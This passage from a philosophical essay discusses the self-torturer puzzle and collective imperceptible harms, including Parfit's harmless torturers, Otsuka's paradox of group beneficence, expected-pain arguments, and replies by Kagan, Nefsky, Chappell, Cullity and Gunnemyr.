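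Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each cigarette carries a 1-in-100,000 risk of cancer and a heavy smoker smokes 200,000 in her lifetime. Her overall chance of cancer is about 86 percent. If the pleasure of all those cigarettes is not worth an 86 percent chance of cancer, the pleasure of one is not worth a risk of about 1 in 231,000. Each cigarette carries more than twice that risk. A smoker who thinks each cigarette is worthwhile but a lifetime of smoking is a disaster has therefore misjudged the first cigarette, much as the self-torturer misjudges some of his steps.

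If someone smokes five cigarettes and stops, and all five involved the same trade-off as the sixth, she made a small mistake five times. In real life the trade-offs are seldom the same. The first few cigarettes may satisfy her curiosity, or come at a party where she would feel awkward refusing, and the theory then allows her to smoke them and quit. The rigid verdict looks correct for the car seat, since most parents would agree that they should strap the child in every time.

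### Projects with no decisive step

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. A book takes many sessions of work, but missing any one of them would not stop the writer from finishing it. Suppose that on a Sunday afternoon she puts down the newspaper and goes back to her desk. She could have read another article and still finished the book, but she has no reason to regret going back to work. If she had always read another article, she would never have written the book.

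Someone who needs milk and will pass seven shops on the way home doesn't have to stop at any particular one, but once they have passed six, they must go into the seventh. Writing a book has no comparable last moment when work becomes required. Tenenbaum and Raffman infer that a vague project requires a person to do enough over the whole period, and permits them to work on it at particular moments even when something else would be more rewarding. They use the term "top-down irrationality" for violating the requirement without making a mistake at any one moment.

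The self-torturer has two projects, to make enough money and to live a life relatively free of pain. The second permits him to turn down a payment, and the first keeps him from turning them all down. He is rational if he ends up with acceptable amounts of money and freedom from pain. He doesn't need to stop at an exact point or to have planned one. Barry is offered only a single injection, so he faces no series that threatens his project. He therefore has no such permission and should take the money.

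The account fits Non-Segmentation without requiring anyone to give up ordinary preferences, but it gives the self-torturer very little guidance when he most needs it. He may stop in any week, but there is no week in which he must, and going from 999 to 1,000 is no more a mistake than any other step. Gustafsson rules this out by adopting the principle that if a person with acceptable preferences makes an irrational series of choices, at least one of those choices must be irrational. The decision theorist Paul Weirich, whom Tenenbaum and Raffman quote as an opponent, applies the same idea to swimming the English Channel, which he would recommend only if starting, continuing at each moment and finishing were each the best thing to do at the time.

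## What follows for tiny harms and benefits spread over many people?

The self-torturer makes a thousand choices and bears all the pain himself. Moral philosophers were already debating cases in which a thousand people make one choice each and someone else feels the resulting pain or relief. The two best-known examples come from Parfit's *Reasons and persons* (1984).

In the first, a thousand torturers have a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button once, which slightly increases the current running through every victim. Nobody can feel the difference one press makes, but a thousand presses leave all the victims in severe pain. Cullity (2000) retells the second in *Pooled Beneficence*. A thousand people each have a pint of water that they could pour into a tank, to be shared equally among a thousand desperately thirsty men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, a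 little more than half a millilitre.

A torturer may say that he has done nothing wrong, since no victim feels worse because of him. A donor may keep her pint because no man would feel better for it. Cullity calls people who accept this reasoning imperceptibilists. Their conclusion is hard to believe, but Spiekermann shows that avoiding it has a price, because four plausible claims cannot all be true:

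1. Only an act's own effects, given what everyone else does, can make it wrong.
2. The only relevant effect is harm that someone experiences.
3. No single press changes what any victim experiences, although all the presses together do.
4. Pressing the button is wrong.

Imperceptibilists deny that pressing is wrong, while Parfit denies that only an act's own effects count. Arntzenius and McCarthy's reply to Quinn suggests that we could instead deny that every individual press leaves the victims' experience unchanged.

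### Parfit's answer and Otsuka's paradox

Parfit believed that people could harm others imperceptibly, but he wanted an answer for readers who disagreed. He imagined two assassins who shoot a man at the same moment, each with a bullet that would have killed him by itself. Neither changed whether the man died, yet we can hardly acquit both. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Similarly, a donor can have a duty to give because the donors together help. He added that nobody has a reason to join a group already so large that a member could have held back without reducing the benefit.

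In *The paradox of group beneficence*, Otsuka (1991) used this condition to argue against Parfit. According to Cullity, Otsuka pointed out that if all benefits are perceptible, any donor could have kept her pint without reducing the benefit. Every group is then too large, and nobody has a reason to join one.

Otsuka also found a loop like the self-torturer's, with pints in place of settings. Suppose each pint could do a little perceptible good somewhere else. Taking one pint out of a full tank then improves matters, because the thirsty men notice nothing and somebody else gains. The same is true of each further pint until the tank is empty. But a full tank does more good than a thousand small benefits elsewhere, so the last outcome is worse than the first.

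Otsuka's solution was to accept imperceptible benefits, which surprisingly implies that a donor should sometimes give her pint to one man instead of adding it to the tank. Suppose that the value of water to a man falls in a straight line as he drinks, from 1 unit per pint at his first sip to 0 once he has had a full pint. A pint poured into an empty tank then does 1 unit of good in total, a pint poured into a half-full tank does half a unit, and the last pint does almost none. A donor who gives her whole pint to one man who has had nothing does half a unit of good, because that is the water's average value as he drinks it. If she can find such a man, she should therefore add to the tank only until it is half full, a tipping point like the one on the self-torturer's dial.

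### Counting expected pain

In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy apply their diagnosis of Quinn's argument to moral puzzles about tiny harms and benefits spread over many people. The torturers make the same mistake about their victims that the self-torturer makes about himself. Even if a victim cannot tell 411 presses from 412, he may be in moderate rather than slight pain a little more often at 412.

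The figures from the self-torturer example can serve as an illustration. Suppose one press raises each victim's chance of moderate pain from 3.7 to 4 percent. With a thousand victims, that makes

1,000 × 0.003 = 3 expected extra cases of moderate pain.

If pressing the button never reduces anyone's pain and affects each victim independently, the chance that it affects none of the thousand victims is 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A torturer who thinks he made no difference is then very probably wrong, although nobody could tell him whom he hurt.

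Not every press can raise a victim's chance of moderate pain by 0.3 percentage points, since a thousand such presses would raise it by 300 points. If the presses together take each victim from no chance of severe pain to certainty, the average press adds a tenth of a percentage point to each victim's chance, or one expected case of severe pain across a thousand victims. Parfit compares his torturers with others who each inflict all thousand increases on a single victim. Nobody would call those torturers harmless, and the victims suffer just as much in both cases.

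This calculation differs from dividing the total harm by the number of people involved. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects to that method with a case in which five people save 25 lives, although four would have been enough. If the lives are divided equally, each rescuer is credited with five, which could justify joining the rescue instead of saving somebody else who will otherwise die. Expected pain depends on how one more act changes the victims' chances, so a fifth rescuer who knows that four are already there gets no credit.

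Real contributions can be larger than they seem. Spiekermann cites an estimate by the philosopher and economist John Broome that the lifetime emissions of a typical person in a rich country wipe out more than six months of healthy human life. A flight from London to New York does between $10 and $100 of damage. A short pleasure drive does far less, which again raises the question of whether it does any damage at all.

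### Must some press make a difference?

Kagan defends a conclusion close to Arntzenius and McCarthy's, though he learned of their paper only after finishing his own. In his first example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 he sells. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1-in-25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more suffers.

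Kagan thinks that torture by tiny increases has the same structure, because the victim's answer to "are you in pain?" must change at some press. The change in how he feels may be very slight, with him reporting mild discomfort perhaps eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). According to Gunnemyr's *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (2021), she thinks that a victim who may answer only yes or no will sometimes change his answer without feeling anything new. She then restates Kagan's argument without the answers. The victim is not in pain at 0 presses, and if he is not in pain after some number of presses, one more will not put him in pain. It follows that he is not in pain after a thousand presses. Kagan takes this absurd result to show that some press makes a difference the victim can feel.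 But the same reasoning about grains of sand would show that a single grain can turn something into a heap. Since philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in that argument, Kagan cannot just assume that the mistake in his own is the premise that one more press will not put the victim in pain.

Gunnemyr's 2024 paper partly supports each side. The threshold he derives from theories of vagueness supports Kagan, but it may be only a boundary in the use of the words "in pain". If "tall" started at exactly 180 centimetres, a growing boy would feel nothing special as he passed that height. Gunnemyr also doubts that triangulation must always work. A victim may be unsure whether his present state feels different from having no current at all, and it may be unclear whether he is unsure, and so on without end. So there may be no first press that clearly makes a difference, even by indirect comparison.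 If Gunnemyr is right, this also weakens Tenenbaum and Raffman's proof that triangulation must succeed somewhere in the series.

Neither objection undermines the 1997 argument's appeal to frequencies, because "I'm not sure" and silence can be counted as answers too. Some press must still change the percentage of times the victim gives each answer, whatever the right theory of vagueness is.

Another of Nefsky's examples comes closer to being a problem. In it, a meter registers only whole kilovolts while somebody raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Near one kilovolt the reading may jump at any moment, and the cause is probably a disturbance in the machine or the room. Likewise, a victim may switch from calling his pain "slight" to calling it "moderate" because his attention wandered, not because of the latest press.

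Chappell answers in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that, whatever the disturbance was, there was a lowest voltage at which the meter would have jumped just then. So some increase was necessary for the jump, though perhaps not the latest one. Suppose random disturbances shift the voltage by up to 500 volts either way before the meter rounds it to the nearest kilovolt. At 600 volts the meter reads one kilovolt in 60 percent of trials, and at 601 volts in 60.1 percent. The disturbances explain why the reading jumps when it does, but over many trials they also make very small differences detectable with a crude meter.

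An imperceptibilist could still say that the current changes what the victims say without changing what they feel. This may be true of some of the extra reports, but it can hardly be true of all of them at every step, because the victims end up in agony. If only one in ten of the extra reports of moderate pain were accurate, the press in the earlier illustration would still cause 0.3 expected cases, down from 3.

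The reply works less well for values that are not matters of degree. A commenter on Chappell's post imagines two people with equal claims to millions of gallons of water, one of whom gets a drop more. The commenter thinks only rough equality matters, so the extra drop isn't even slightly unfair. Chappell suggests that each drop might make the division very slightly less fair, but admits this case is more compelling than the ones about pain.

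### Donations that may change nothing

Cullity argues that gifts to large aid agencies often make no difference to the hungry, perceptible or not. An agency estimates the need and its likely income, then ships food in bulk, rather than buying one more meal whenever a donation arrives. If one donor holds back, the agency makes up the shortfall with extra fundraising or savings on administration. Cullity therefore denies that a single donation has even a small chance of triggering another shipment.

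Shops and suppliers also have buffers. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against appealing to expected consequences in such cases. Chappell's *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) describes Budolfson's point that someone who knows about the buffers in a supply chain may be confident that she is nowhere near the threshold at which her purchase would matter.

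These points cannot be true of every contribution. If an agency sends no food when it gets no donations and ten shipments when it gets a million, some of those donations must have raised the chance of a shipment. But the points can be true of a particular contribution when the contributor knows where it falls. Kagan accepts this. He imagines a shopper who knows that the butcher will sell exactly 66 other chickens that day, and he concludes that her purchase has no bad results for a consequentialist to condemn. Most people know much less than she does. Gunnemyr adds that whatever they know, such as the likely margin in an election, should be included in the calculation and is not an objection to it.

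Cullity bases the duty to give on fairness, so he does not need the calculation. If we would act wrongly by ignoring needy people whom we could help one by one, and we can help them better through a shared fund, then we would also act wrongly together by failing to support the fund. A person who leaves this to others is like a passenger who rides without paying on a train that uses an honor system. His fare makes no difference to whether the train runs, but he still treats himself as an exception. But the argument applies only while other people are doing their part. If the other 999 torturers have all pressed, the last one is not exploiting anyone's restraint, and we need another objection to his joining them.

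Gunnemyr thinks that expected harm is also an incomplete explanation after the event. Each customer had a reason not to buy a chicken because she didn't know how many others would. But if the butcher reorders at 25 and sells 26, any one customer could have stayed at home without changing the order. Gunnemyr finds it strange to conclude that no customer caused the order or deserves blame for it. On his view, each had a reason not to buy because her purchase made the bad outcome more secure, meaning that more things would have had to go differently to prevent it.

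### One person and a thousand people

The self-torturer is paid for his own pain, so he can reasonably accept a small increase in expected pain when the payment is large enough. The torturers' victims receive nothing, so a press that adds even a little to their expected pain needs some other justification, and the torturer's own enjoyment or pay is a poor one. Arntzenius and McCarthy therefore have less to prove in the moral case than in the prudential one. They can answer a torturer who says he does no harm by showing that his press adds to the victims' expected pain, but to answer Quinn they have to show that some step harms the self-torturer more than the $10,000 benefits him.

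The self-torturer also controls every later step. He can choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, but a torturer who presses once has no series of his own to plan. Spiekermann thinks this makes the problem harder. We can criticize a habitual driver for a year of driving, which does perceptible harm even if no single trip does, but the torturer has no such pattern to criticize. He resembles Barry, the man with back pain who receives only one offer. Tenenbaum and Raffman's account allows Barry to accept, so if we applied it to the torturers one at a time, we would have no objection to any of them. Arntzenius and McCarthy judge each step by what it adds, so their reply applies whether one person takes all the steps or a thousand people take one each.

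Adding up pain is harder when it belongs to different people, because nobody experiences the combined pain of a thousand victims as the self-torturer experiences all of his own. The illustration of three extra cases could describe two different situations. In the first, three people go from slight to moderate pain for as long as the current lasts, and the others feel no change. In the second, each of the thousand spends 0.3 percent more of the day in moderate pain, which is about four minutes each and 72 hours altogether. Someone who objects to adding pains across people can still condemn the press in the first situation, because it seriously harms three people. In the second, they would find that each of the thousand has only a very small complaint.

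Gunnemyr discusses an argument by Zach Barnett (2018) that tests whether such small differences matter without relying on anyone's reports. Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one to a step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop of water, the canteen on the second holds two, and so on up to ten thousand. The traveller at the bottom offers to move to the top if everyone else will move down a step. She would gain 9,999 drops, and each of the others would lose one. If losing one drop never makes anyone's thirst worse, the move relieves her suffering without adding to anyone else's. But if the travellers repeated the move until everyone was back on their original step with their original canteen, each of the ten thousand moves would supposedly have reduced the group's suffering.

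Barnett concludes that a single drop must matter to the person who loses it. Erik Carlson, Magnus Jedenheim-Edling and Jens Johansson (2021) noticed that he assumes a group cannot suffer more unless one of its members does. Without this assumption, the 9,999 travellers who move down might suffer more as a group even if none of them does individually. Gunnemyr replies that a donor still has a reason to pour her pint into the tank, because the water relieves either the individual men or the group they form.
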